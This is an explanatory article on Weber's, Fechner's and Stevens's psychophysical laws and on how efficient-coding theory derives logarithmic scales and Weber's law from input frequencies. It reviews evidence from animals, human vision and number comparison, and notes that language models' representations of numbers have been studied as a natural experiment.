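# Efficient coding, Weber's law and the geometry of learned neural representations

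## Weber's law, Fechner's law and Stevens's law

According to Weber's law, the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer reliably detects grows in proportion to the magnitude of the stimulus. Psychologists call this change the discrimination threshold, or just-noticeable difference. The law is a founding result of psychophysics, the field that measures how perception depends on physical quantities. It holds approximately for weight, length, loudness, brightness and number. In practice, this means that people and animals compare magnitudes by their ratio.

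There are several competing explanations for why nervous systems represent small magnitudes more precisely than large ones. One of them, efficient coding, starts from limited capacity. A nervous system cannot represent every magnitude precisely, so it does best to give the most precision to the magnitudes it encounters most often, which in many environments are the small ones. This argument does not depend on biological neurons, and artificial neural networks also learn from data in which small numbers far outnumber large ones. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether these networks arrange magnitudes in the same way, and for the same reason.

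### What Weber found

Ernst Heinrich Weber, professor of anatomy at Leipzig, came to the law through experiments on touch. He compared weights resting on a supported hand with weights that the hand lifted. In *Ueber den Tastsinn* (1835), he reported that under the best conditions people could tell 15 ounces from 14, and that the same ratio was the limit for smaller units of weight. Similarly, people with a good eye could tell a line of 100 millimetres from one of 101 but could not detect a smaller difference, while between lines about 4 millimetres long they could easily see a difference of a fraction of a millimetre. For pitch, the limit was a difference of about one part in two hundred.

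In symbols, if s is the stimulus and Δs the threshold, then

Δs = k·s

where the constant k is the Weber fraction. Weber's own figures put it near 0.07 for weight, 0.01 for the length of lines and 0.005 for pitch. Take k = 0.1 as a round number. Telling 100 grams from 110 is then exactly as hard as telling 1,000 grams from 1,100, and an observer who notices 10 extra grams on the lighter weight has almost no chance of noticing them on the heavier one.

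Observers make errors gradually more often as a difference shrinks, so the experimenter has to define the threshold by choosing a cut-off, say 75% correct. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, point out that this choice is a convention and that k depends on it, with a laxer cut-off giving a smaller Weber fraction. Under Weber's law, k stays the same across magnitudes once the cut-off is fixed. Weber fractions from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if the laboratories used the same cut-off.

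### Fechner's step to a logarithmic scale

Gustav Fechner, whose *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860 gave the field its name, wanted to measure sensation itself. The usual account of his reasoning goes by counting thresholds. Start at a stimulus a and move up by one just-noticeable step at a time. With k = 0.1 and a start at 100 grams, the steps fall at 110, 121, 133.1 and so on, each 1.1 times the last. After n steps the stimulus is a(1 + k)ⁿ, so the number of steps between a and a larger stimulus b is

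n = log(b/a) / log(1 + k).

About 24 steps separate 100 grams from 1 kilogram, and another 24 separate 1 kilogram from 10. If every step adds the same amount of sensation, then multiplying the stimulus by a fixed factor always adds the same amount of sensation, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. This is Fechner's law, in which sensation is proportional to log(s/s₀), where s₀ is the weakest stimulus that the observer can detect.

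The conclusion assumes that every threshold is an equal step of sensation, which psychologists now call Fechner's postulate. Weber's experiments do not establish this, because they record which stimuli people confuse and do not measure how large a difference feels.

Historically the story is odder. Dzhafarov and Colonius show that neither of Fechner's own derivations used thresholds. He began from a principle about sensation, that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and added that felt differences along a scale sum. Write F for the function that turns a ratio into a felt difference. For any three stimuli a, b and c in rising order,

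F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a),

and the only well-behaved function that turns multiplication into addition in this way is a logarithm. The mathematics is sound. The premise, though, already asserts about sensation what Weber had found about thresholds, and Fechner caused lasting confusion by calling both of them "Weber's law". As Dzhafarov and Colonius stress, Weber's law, the equal-step postulate and the ratio principle are logically independent: any one can be true while the other two are false.

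They see Fechner's lasting contribution as the more general idea of adding up sensitivity along a scale. If an observer's sensitivity falls as 1/s, which requires Weber's law to hold exactly, the total is logarithmic in s. If it falls more slowly, as 1/s^q with q between 0 and 1, the total is a power function of s with exponent 1 − q.

### Stevens's power law

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, thought that counting confusions was the wrong way to measure sensation. He asked people directly. In his method of magnitude estimation an observer hears a series of tones, for example, and gives each a number proportional to how loud it seems. According to Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, the answers for continua of the "how much" sort, such as loudness, brightness and heaviness, follow a power law:

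sensation = c·s^β

The constant c only sets the units, while the exponent β determines how the scale curves. Sensation is linear in the stimulus at β = 1, and the curve becomes nearly logarithmic as β approaches 0. Stevens's exponents ranged from about 0.3 for loudness and brightness to about 3.5 for electric current through the fingers. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in intensity only about doubles the loudness. Doubling the current, with an exponent of 3.5, makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. A logarithmic scale cannot produce this second result because it always compresses.

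Under Fechner's law, a constant ratio between stimuli produces a constant difference in sensation, whereas under Stevens's law it produces a constant ratio of sensations. *Stevens power law*, an entry in the standard acoustical terminology from ASA Standards, presents Stevens's law as the replacement for Fechner's.

Stevens argued against the equal-step postulate by comparing loudness with confusability. The sone is a unit of loudness built from direct judgements. The difference in loudness between tones of 100 and 101 sones is twice that between tones of 1.0 and 1.5 sones, yet listeners confuse the first pair more often. If that is right, a just-noticeable step is a far larger increase in loudness at the loud end than at the quiet end. Stevens disputed what Fechner's followers had built on Weber's law, but not the law itself, at least in a modified form with a small constant added for faint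 stimuli.

Weber's law leads to a logarithm under the postulate that each threshold adds a fixed amount of sensation. If each threshold instead adds a fixed proportion of the current sensation, which psychologists call Brentano's law, adding up the same thresholds gives Stevens's power function. Zeng (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception*, builds a theory of hearing on a general form of Brentano's law.

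Stevens's method also has a weakness, because it assumes that the observer's numbers accurately reflect sensation. Zeng cites hearing researchers who refused to relate loudness estimates to discrimination at all because they suspected that non-sensory factors shape the estimates. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), Dehaene considered the dispute still unresolved and added that even a linear scale can reproduce Weber's law if its noise grows with magnitude.

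The word "logarithmic" tends to obscure the difference between what is observed and what is inferred. Experimenters have observed that thresholds grow with magnitude and, going a little further, that judgements depend on ratios. For example, someone who picks the heavier of 100 and 130 grams nine times in ten should do about as well with 1,000 and 1,300 grams, and experiments can check this at every level of difficulty. The logarithmic internal scale is an inference that needs an assumption about sensation or about noise. According to *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025), Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, declined to make this inference. He took Weber's result as a law of judgement, describing how people compare sensations, and left open how sensation grows.

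### How well the law holds

The broadest test so far comes from animals. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, screened 3,780 studies and obtained 40 usable estimates from 34 of them, covering 29 species from roundworms and insects to frogs, birds and mammals. To each dataset they fitted the formula

perceived difference = ΔI / I^m

where ΔI is the difference between two stimuli and I their average size. (They write the exponent as k, but it is not the Weber fraction.) The exponent gives the rate at which thresholds grow. At m = 1 the formula is Weber's law, and at m = 0 only the absolute difference matters. At m = 0.5 a tenfold larger stimulus raises the threshold about threefold.

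| Exponent m | Usual name | Threshold when the stimulus grows tenfold | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Weber's law | Grows about tenfold | 13 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Near miss | Grows less than tenfold | 8 |
| Above 1 | Opposite miss | Grows more than tenfold | 10 |
| Below 0 | Reversed effect | Shrinks | 3 |
| Not distinguishable from 0 | No detected effect | No detected change | 6 |

The average exponent was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.29), which is close to Weber's law, but the results varied widely. An estimated 99.89% of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than sampling error (the I² statistic). Differences between species accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and neither the sense involved nor the type of task made a significant difference. The count of 13 is generous, because a dataset qualified whenever its confidence interval included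 1 and excluded 0, and some of the intervals were wide.

Choice experiments measure perception imperfectly, as Worsley and colleagues acknowledge. A foraging animal may return to the poorer of two options in order to explore, and the analysis would count that as a failure to discriminate. A single exponent also cannot describe an animal that discriminates best at intermediate magnitudes, a pattern found in one of the included studies. Still, it is hard to attribute departures from Weber's law in both directions to these problems alone. The departures fit poorly with theories that make Weber's law inevitable, and better with theories that make it a common result of something that varies. Efficient coding is a theory of the second kind, but the meta-analysis does not test it because its variables did not include how often each animal encounters each magnitude.

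Careful measurements show that human hearing nearly follows Weber's law. For a pure tone of 1,000 hertz, Zeng finds that the Weber fraction is proportional to intensity to the power −0.09, so it falls by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in intensity. The discrimination threshold therefore grows as intensity to the power 0.91. If each threshold counts as an equal step in loudness, adding up the steps gives a power function with an exponent of 0.09, which is hardly different from a logarithm. Stevens's listeners, however, gave loudness ratings with an exponent of about 0.3. This gap is an example of the disagreement between Fechner's and Stevens's laws, and better threshold measurements would not close it.

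### Numbers and the mental number line

Weber's law extends to number, so the properties of sense organs are unlikely to explain it fully. Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how an educated adult decides which of two digits is larger. The adult might recall a stored fact, count in some way, or compare the digits as people compare two weights. Participants answered faster and made fewer errors the further apart the two digits were, which recalling stored facts would not obviously explain. *Zero as a semantic boundary* describes this result as the first report of the distance effect.

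There is also a size effect, which makes larger numbers harder to compare when the distance between them is the same. *Cognitive control in number processing* gives examples of both effects. People are slower to compare 4 and 5 than 1 and 9 (distance), and slower to compare 517 and 519 than 17 and 19 (size). Both effects follow if difficulty depends on the ratio of the two numbers. Many psychologists therefore posit a "mental number line", an internal scale on which numbers lie in order, with larger numbers closer together or represented less precisely.

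That reading is contested for written numbers. In *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026) describe an alternative in which the size and distance effects are separate and only look like a ratio effect when combined. In this account, small numbers are easier to compare because people see them more often, and distant numbers are easier because one is strongly associated with "small" and the other with "large". In earlier experiments with invented digits, the size effect depended mainly on how often each symbol appeared. Both sides accept the ratio account for arrays of dots.

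Brain recordings give more direct evidence about the internal scale. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller trained two monkeys to compare groups of dots and found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that each responded most to a particular number. The response curves were lopsided and differed in width on an ordinary axis, but became symmetrical bells of equal width on a logarithmic one. Dehaene took this as support for a logarithmic number line. He also reports that a power function fitted only slightly worse, and the recordings covered only the numbers 1 to 5, so they are better evidence for compression than for a logarithm in particular. The monkeys had seen those numbers about equally often in training, which suggests that the compression did not come from the experiment.

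### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers from the previous layer. The multipliers, called weights, start out random. During training, a formula measures the error in the network's output on each example, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model trains on text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer revises. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models studied in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A researcher can give it one sentence containing 7 and another containing 700, read off a vector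 from each, and measure the distance between them. The pattern of distances and directions among such vectors is the network's representational geometry.

Cacioli treats these models as a natural experiment. Animals encounter a skewed distribution of magnitudes, but they also have biological limits, since neurons use energy and can fire only so fast. A language model also learns from a skewed distribution, because small numbers dominate written text, but it doesn't have those biological limits. If its vectors for numbers are still spaced logarithmically, then logarithmic spacing doesn't require those limits.

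## How efficient coding derives a logarithmic scale from input frequencies

Efficient coding is a way to calculate the best trade-off between precision for common values and precision for rare ones. The result is an encoding function f(s), which assigns an internal value to each stimulus value s. If the frequency of each magnitude is inversely proportional to its size, and the best code is the one that carries the most information, then f(s) is a logarithm and discrimination thresholds follow Weber's law. Changing the input frequencies or the criterion for the best code changes the shape of the scale.

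### From redundancy to precision

The idea grew out of the information theory that Claude Shannon published in the late 1940s. Shannon measured the information in an event by its improbability. A one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten bits, and a certain event carries none. A stream of messages is redundant if it carries less information than its channel could, for example because a few messages make up most of the traffic or one part of a message predicts the rest.

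In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) used a guessing game to show that ordinary scenes are highly redundant. He divided a picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells, each white, black or brown, and six people guessed the colours one cell at a time. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six made between 13 and 26, and Attneave estimated that the picture was at least 97.5% redundant. He argued that a brain could not cope with scenes that lacked redundancy, because the number of possible states of a retina with four million cones, each either firing or silent, has 1.2 million digits. He concluded that a major function of perception is to describe the input more economically than the receptors do.

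Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, turned this into a hypothesis about nerve cells. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that sensory relays recode their input so that fewer impulses carry almost the same information. His smallest example has two fibres entering a relay and two leaving it. In a short interval each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, and 24 ways to pair them one to one. All 24 codes preserve the information, but some use fewer impulses on average than others. The two codes that use the fewest pair the most common input with the silent output and the rarest input with the output in which both fibres fire.

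Barlow's argument uses input frequencies but cannot yield a discrimination threshold. For simplicity, he assumed noiseless nerves, so the receiver never confuses two messages and the code represents all messages equally precisely. His code also depends only on the rank order of the frequencies. Weber's law describes how often people confuse neighbouring values, so explaining it requires a noisy code whose precision depends on the actual frequencies.

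In 1981 Simon Laughlin compared the response curve of a neuron in the blowfly's eye with the distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings, and found a close match. His work dealt with single neurons. Ganguli and Simoncelli gave the general solution for many noisy neurons in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012). Their later paper, *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016), gives Weber's law as a common example of the uneven precision that their theory is meant to explain.

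### The premises

A simplified version of the argument needs only one internal value for each stimulus. Let the encoding function f(s) run from 0 to 1, and let random noise of constant size σ disturb the internal value. Near a stimulus s, precision depends on how steep f is compared with the noise:

J(s) = f′(s)² / σ²

Here f′(s) is the slope of f, and J(s) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a noisy response identifies the stimulus. Where the slope is steeper, neighbouring stimuli produce responses that are further apart, so noise causes fewer confusions between them. The discrimination threshold is proportional to 1/√J(s), or equivalently to σ/f′(s).

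The capacity limit follows from the bounded range. Because f can rise only from 0 to 1, a steeper slope in one place means a shallower slope elsewhere. In symbols, the total of √J(s) over all stimuli is a fixed number c:

∫ √J(s) ds = c

Since √J is inversely proportional to the threshold, its integral is proportional to the number of Fechner's just-noticeable steps between the smallest stimulus and the largest. The limit on the integral therefore fixes the number of steps, and the theory determines how they should be distributed across the stimulus range.

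The last two premises are an input distribution and an objective. The code must fit the input distribution p(s), which gives the frequency of each value and is assumed to be known and stable. The objective determines which codes are better than others. The usual choice is infomax, under which the best code carries as much information as possible about the stimulus.

The derivation approximates both the noise and the objective. Wei and Stocker (2017), who use the same capacity limit in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, assume that most of the uncertainty comes from small internal noise. If the stimulus itself is blurred or ambiguous, they expect that uncertainty to set the threshold and p(s) to matter much less. The derivation also replaces information with a formula based on J(s). Manning, Alexander and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformations of sensory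 information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* that this substitution works best if the noise is weak and normally distributed. Ganguli and Simoncelli add that it works badly with few neurons or very short responses, although they need only the best code to be roughly the same under the formula as under the true measure.

### Maximising information

With these premises, infomax amounts to making

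∫ p(s) log J(s) ds

as large as possible while the total of √J stays at c. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. A little extra √J at the value s is worth 2p(s)/√J(s), which is larger for common values and smaller for values that the code already represents precisely. If the return were higher at 5 than at 50, moving some precision from 50 to 5 would improve the code. In the best code no such move helps, so the return is equal everywhere. That requires √J(s) to be proportional to p(s), which gives

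J(s) = c²·p(s)²
threshold ∝ 1/p(s)

A value that occurs ten times as often as another therefore has a threshold one-tenth the size.

With constant noise, the slope of f is proportional to √J, and therefore to p(s). Integrating the slope from the smallest stimulus gives the cumulative distribution, so f(s) is the proportion of inputs smaller than s, or the percentile of s. The chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* in the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* reaches the same result by counting firing rates. A neuron with M distinguishable firing rates can carry at most log₂ M bits, and it reaches that maximum when it uses all the rates equally often. A percentile scale meets this condition because a tenth of all inputs fall in each tenth of the scale.

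Ganguli and Simoncelli derive the threshold result from a more realistic model. It has N neurons, each responding most strongly to its own preferred stimulus, and a limit R on the average number of impulses per second. The model can vary two things along the stimulus scale: how densely the neurons' preferred stimuli are packed, d(s), and how strongly the neurons respond, g(s). Packing them twice as densely also makes each response curve half as wide and twice as steep, so J(s) is proportional to d(s)²·g(s). The infomax solution is

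d(s) = N·p(s), g(s) = R

The solution varies the density of neurons and gives them all the same peak response. Common stimuli get more neurons, with narrower response curves. Substituting the solution back gives J(s) proportional to R·N²·p(s)², and again a threshold proportional to 1/p(s). Adding neurons or impulses lowers every threshold by the same factor, so the predicted shape of the threshold curve can be tested without knowing N or R. The derivation assumes that the whole population is a stretched copy of a uniform one, which Ganguli and Simoncelli call perhaps their strongest assumption. Without it the problem has no unique solution.

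Now let p(s) be proportional to 1/s between a smallest value a and a largest value b. (The range must be finite, because the total of 1/s is otherwise infinite.) The cumulative distribution is

f(s) = log(s/a) / log(b/a)

and the threshold is proportional to s. This is a logarithmic scale together with Weber's law. Fechner needed to assume that every threshold adds the same amount of sensation, and this derivation does not, because f(s) describes an internal code and makes no claim about how large a stimulus feels.

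### Thirty levels for the values from 1 to 1,000

Suppose a system has 30 internal levels for values between 1 and 1,000, and each value s occurs with frequency proportional to 1/s. Inputs between 1 and 10 are then as common as inputs between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The infomax code uses every level equally often, so each of these three ranges gets ten levels. By the same reasoning, every level spans the same ratio, 10^0.1, or about 1.26. The lowest level runs from 1 to 1.26, the next to 1.58 and the next to 2.00. The highest runs from 794 to 1,000. Each level's width is about 26% of its lower edge, which is Weber's law in a coarse form.

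Thirty equally used levels carry log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Equal spacing on a linear scale would reduce this to about 3.1 bits. Each level would be 33.3 units wide, so the lowest would run from 1 to about 34 and contain 51% of all inputs.

Many distributions fall with size more slowly or more quickly than 1/s. A convenient family has p(s) proportional to s^−α, where α is the input-frequency exponent. Under infomax, the threshold then grows as s^α, and f(s) is logarithmic only when α = 1. For any other α, f(s) is a power function with exponent 1 − α, up to a shift and a rescaling.

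| α | Levels for 1 to 10 | Levels for 10 to 100 | Levels for 100 to 1,000 | Threshold when the value grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all values equally common) | 1% | 9% | 90% | Unchanged |
| 0.77 | 18% | 30% | 52% | Grows 5.9 times |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Grows 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% | Grows 32 times |

The row for α = 0.77 roughly matches the exponent for numbers in written text. Its code is strongly compressed compared with the linear one in the top row, but it is not logarithmic. The lowest level covers 1 to 1.70, a ratio of 1.7, while the highest covers 890 to 1,000, a ratio of about 1.12, so the Weber fraction falls as values grow. A system that used the logarithmic code for this distribution would lose only about 0.14 bits out of 4.9. Even if efficient coding is correct, then, it only weakly favours the optimal code over the logarithmic one, and a measured scale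 could easily fall between the two.

This family covers all the kinds of departure from Weber's law that Worsley and colleagues found in animals. An α between 0 and 1 produces a near miss, and an α above 1 makes thresholds grow faster than the stimulus. If large values are more common than small ones, α is negative and thresholds shrink as the stimulus grows. Because the family is so broad, the theory is easy to fit to thresholds after the fact. Testing it requires measuring p(s) separately, as several experiments on animals and people have tried to do.

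Even with α as a free parameter, the theory can fail to fit data on hearing. Zeng's discrimination thresholds for a pure tone require α = 0.91, whereas Stevens's loudness ratings would require an α of about 0.7. No single α fits both, so under infomax with constant noise, loudness judgements cannot simply be reports of f(s).

### Other objectives

In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that he and Attneave had failed to appreciate how much the best code depends on what the information is used for. By then he thought he had overemphasised compression, which suits a communication line better than a brain that must learn and act.

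Suppose instead that the system has to estimate each stimulus with the smallest average squared error, which is about ∫ p(s)/J(s) ds. Under the same capacity limit, the best code has J(s) proportional to p(s)^(2/3), a much flatter allocation than infomax gives. Infomax encodes rare values very coarsely, so their errors are large, and squaring gives large errors more weight. Moving some precision from common values to rare ones therefore reduces the average squared error. With p(s) proportional to 1/s and 30 levels, the three decades, from smallest to largest values, now get about 4%, 17% and 79% of the levels, instead of a third each.

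Morais and Pillow (2018), in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, show that a wide range of objectives leads to the same form,

J(s) ∝ p(s)^q

in which only the exponent q changes. Combining this with p(s) proportional to s^−α gives a threshold that grows as s^(αq/2). Weber's law therefore requires

αq = 2

*Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2021) derives q for several tasks under the capacity limit used above. In one task, the observer chooses the larger of two stimuli and receives a reward proportional to the one chosen, so the observer loses far more reward by confusing 10 with 100 than by confusing 10 with 11.

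| Objective | q | Threshold when p ∝ 1/s and the value grows tenfold | α that gives Weber's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information (infomax) | 2 | Grows 10 times | 1 |
| Most reward, if reward is proportional to the chosen value | 4/3 | Grows 4.6 times | 1.5 |
| Lowest average threshold | 1 | Grows 3.2 times | 2 |
| Lowest squared error | 2/3 | Grows 2.2 times | 3 |

The inverse-proportional distribution thus leads to Weber's law only for particular objectives. Under squared error, the required α of 3 gives a distribution so skewed that 99% of the inputs between 1 and 1,000 are smaller than 10. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford also obtain q = 2 without an information-theoretic objective, for an observer who tries to pick the larger of two stimuli as often as possible and for whom all mistakes are equally bad. An animal choosing between patches of food might have this objective if it needed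 only to find the better patch, but usually the size of the difference matters too.

Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, found that a reward-maximising curve fits Laughlin's recordings from a blowfly neuron better than the cumulative distribution does, although this neuron has long been the standard example of an information-maximising code. They treat the result as anecdotal because nobody knows how contrast relates to reward for a blowfly. The coding objective may also vary within one brain. Manning and colleagues estimated q for macaque neurons that respond to small differences between the two eyes' images, and found lower values in a later visual area than in two earlier ones.

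The exponent q depends on the capacity limit as well as the objective, so even a good measurement of q does not identify the objective. Morais and Pillow show that if the limit applies to the total of J^b (b = 1/2 in the derivation above), infomax gives q = 1/b. A suitable limit can therefore make almost any power-law code count as information-maximising. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's population model, minimising squared error gives q = 1/2 instead of the simpler model's 2/3, because their model can also adjust how strongly each neuron responds. If q is left free after the thresholds and inputs are measured, it can be chosen to fit any pair of exponents, so the theory is testable only if the objective and the limit are fixed beforehand.

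### Which premises carry the result

Weber's law and the logarithmic scale do not depend on the same premises. Constant noise is needed for the logarithm, but the relation between thresholds and frequencies survives without it. A model from Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, makes this clear. Its internal value is the number of simple units that switch on, out of a fixed total, and each unit switches on at random with a probability that depends on the stimulus. The randomness is greatest when about half the units are on and disappears when all or none of them are. For many units, the infomax code switches each one on with probability

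sin²(π·F(s)/2)

where F(s) is the cumulative distribution. With values from 1 to 1,000 in proportion to 1/s, the value 10 turns on a quarter of the units and 100 turns on three-quarters. A logarithmic response would turn on one-third and two-thirds. Thresholds still follow Weber's law, since the uneven slope exactly offsets the uneven noise.

The same model can also produce a logarithmic response without Weber's law. In decision by sampling, an older theory of choice, each unit compares the stimulus with one remembered value and switches on if the stimulus is larger. A unit switches on with probability F(s), so the average response is exactly logarithmic when p(s) is proportional to 1/s. But the noise no longer matches the slope, and the Weber fraction is about 40% smaller at 2 than at 32. Measuring either a logarithmic response or Weber's law therefore does not establish the other.

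Decision by sampling also weakens the premise that the system knows p(s). No unit stores the distribution, and frequencies affect the code through memory, because common values are more likely to be remembered. Heng and colleagues doubt that detailed knowledge of frequencies is realistic for judgements such as number or price, where the relevant distribution changes with the situation and learning it takes resources. They found that people comparing groups of dots still adapted to the numbers in the experiment, and that a model with limited knowledge fitted this adaptation better than one with full knowledge. In such cases, the code depends on the sample of values the system has met, which may differ from the long-run distribution.

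The kind of capacity limit matters too, even if infomax and α = 1 both hold. Many neurons that encode intensity, such as those for sound level, have no preferred value and simply fire more as the stimulus grows. Ganguli and Simoncelli solved this case separately. A neuron that starts firing only at high intensities is rarely active, so a strong response from it adds little to the average number of impulses. The best code takes advantage of this and represents high intensities more precisely than p(s) alone would suggest. The threshold becomes proportional to

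√(1 − F(s)) / p(s)

If stimulus values s range from 1 to 1,000 and occur with frequency proportional to 1/s, the Weber fraction is then about 42% lower at 100 than at 1. Maximizing information produces an exact Weber's law only if the constraint treats all stimuli alike.

Efficient coding predicts a particular scale only if capacity is limited. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford note that if J(s) could grow without bound, the system would know every stimulus exactly. *Ambiguous signals and efficient codes* (2025), which studies how several noisy signals can jointly encode a position, includes a term for the strength of the capacity limits. As that term shrinks to zero, each signal can carry an arbitrarily large amount of information. The shape of f then makes no difference, because the system can recover s from the exact value of log s, s³ or any other function that gives each stimulus its own value.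 These functions all keep all the information, as Barlow's 24 codes did, so the input frequencies give no reason to prefer one. Barlow could choose between his codes only because he also wanted to use few impulses.

A preference between codes returns only when the system has a finite number of distinguishable levels, because only then does it matter how many of them go to small values. Noise and a bounded range together impose this limit, but neither does so alone. If the internal range can expand freely, a linear code can overcome any fixed amount of noise by stretching. Without noise, even a narrow range has room for infinitely many distinct values. A fixed set of levels, like the 30 in the example, also imposes the limit.

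Efficient coding requires some limit on precision, but that limit need not be biological. The language models in Cacioli's natural experiment lack biological limits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers has ample room to store a single magnitude. Efficient coding can therefore explain the spacing only if something else in the model or its training limits precision.

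## Whether animals and people discriminate common stimuli better

Efficient coding explains Weber's law only if animals discriminate common values better than rare ones and a magnitude s occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/s. If magnitudes followed some other distribution, a brain could match its precision to its surroundings perfectly and still violate Weber's law. The evidence that animals discriminate common values better is much stronger than the evidence that magnitudes follow a 1/s distribution.

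### The blowfly's contrast curve

Simon Laughlin's work on the blowfly is still the best-known test of frequency matching. For *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (1981), he measured brightness across natural scenes such as lakeside vegetation and converted the readings to contrasts. The cumulative distribution of these contrasts gives the share of the scene that is darker than any given contrast. He then recorded from cells that receive input directly from the fly's photoreceptors. These cells respond with graded changes in voltage instead of impulses, so he measured their response to a sudden step in contrast by the size of the voltage change. The response curve, averaged over six cells, was close to the cumulative distribution, which is the infomax encoding function if noise is constant. The curve was steepest at the contrasts that flies see most often.

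This supports frequency matching but has little bearing on Weber's law. Contrast is the difference between a patch's brightness and the background brightness, divided by the background brightness. A patch 10% brighter than a dim background has the same contrast as a patch 10% brighter than a bright one. A cell that responds only to contrast will therefore respond equally to equal ratios of patch to background brightness, whatever the shape of its response curve. The division by background brightness, which could produce Weber's law for brightness, happens before the cumulative distribution enters the calculation.

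The curve is S-shaped, not logarithmic. It is steepest near zero contrast, where most of the scene lies, and flatter for very dark and very bright patches, whereas a logarithmic curve would be steepest at the dark end. Schaffner and colleagues preferred a reward-maximising curve for the same cells, which is also derived from the measured contrasts with no free parameters. They agree with Laughlin that the curve depends on how often each contrast occurs, but disagree about what it optimises.

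### Orientation, depth and systematic errors

Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, and people detect small rotations best near horizontal and vertical. Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025), in *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, found the first pattern in video of what reached people's retinas outdoors and the second in discrimination tests. They also note that the relative frequency of horizontal and vertical edges depends on the collection of images. Edge frequency and discrimination therefore match mainly in where they peak, and any theory that favoured horizontal and vertical for another reason would predict the same peaks.

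Binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth, allows a numerical comparison of p(s) and J(s). Manning and colleagues estimated the input distribution p(s) from over 100 million measurements on three people, who wore eye and scene trackers while they made a sandwich or walked outdoors. Small disparities are the most common, because surfaces tend to be smooth and points near the one a person is looking at tend to be at a similar distance. They then calculated J(s) in three visual areas from the response curves of 1,007 macaque neurons and fitted the exponent q in J(s) ∝ p(s)^q.

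With the sandwich-making distribution, q was 1.5 in V1 and 1.6 in V2, the two early areas, and about 1.15 in the later area MT. Infomax requires a q of 2, which would make the threshold 10 times smaller for a disparity that is 10 times as common. The estimates imply a threshold 5.6 times smaller in V1 and 3.8 times smaller in MT. Precision therefore increases with frequency in all three areas, but less steeply than infomax requires, and least steeply in MT. Manning and colleagues interpret the shallower relation in MT as a change of objective, from preserving information to supporting discriminations in which large errors matter more than small ones.

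They rightly put more weight on the difference between areas than on the exponents. The walking distribution gives different exponents, although MT still has the lowest. The measurements also combine human experience with monkey neurons. In V2, the match partly fails for sandwich-making. The V2 neurons in the sample respond to the lower visual field, where the task produces mostly disparities nearer than the point of fixation, but their precision is not skewed toward those disparities.

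Efficient coding also predicts how people misjudge stimuli. Wei and Stocker combined an infomax code with a Bayesian observer, who interprets each noisy response in the light of the same input distribution. Noise is even along the internal scale, but a step on that scale covers a wider range of stimuli on the rare side of a value than on the common side. The stimuli compatible with a noisy response therefore extend further towards rare values, and the average estimate shifts the same way. If b(s) is the bias, meaning the average estimate minus the true value, and D(s) is the discrimination threshold, then

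b(s) ∝ d/ds [D(s)²]

Bias should vanish where the threshold is at a peak or a trough and be largest where the threshold changes fastest. For orientation, this means no bias at horizontal, vertical or the exact diagonals and the largest bias in between, as experiments find. If Weber's law holds, the threshold is D = ks, so the slope of D² is proportional to s and the bias should be too. Wei and Stocker found this pattern in published data on the fineness of striped patterns and rates of flicker. Perceived speed also has a bias proportional to s, but with the opposite sign, which they explain by supposing that observers penalise errors in speed differently.

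The relation held across a wide range of variables, and nobody had noticed it before the theory predicted it. But p(s) does not appear in the formula, because the derivation uses it for both the threshold and the bias and then eliminates it. Agreement with the data therefore suggests that the same expectations shape encoding and interpretation, but it does not show that those expectations match the environment. Wei and Stocker make the same point about illusions that depend on context, and they mention data on attention which suggest that the expectations may be subjective. The relation is also not specific to infomax, since Morais and Pillow derived it for their whole family of power-law codes.

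### Changing the frequencies in the laboratory

Experimenters can also set the frequencies of stimuli themselves instead of estimating them. In *Our sense for numbers is imprecise, but efficiently so*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford describe an experiment in which people saw two interleaved series of five numbers and chose the one with the higher average. Small numbers were more common in one condition, large numbers were more common in another, and all numbers were equally common in a third. The best-fitting model had more noise for large numbers when small ones were common, and more noise for small numbers when large ones were common. This reversal took place within a session of about an hour, and it is hard to reconcile with any theory in which larger numbers are always noisier. However, the noise was inferred from people's choices and not measured separately for each number.

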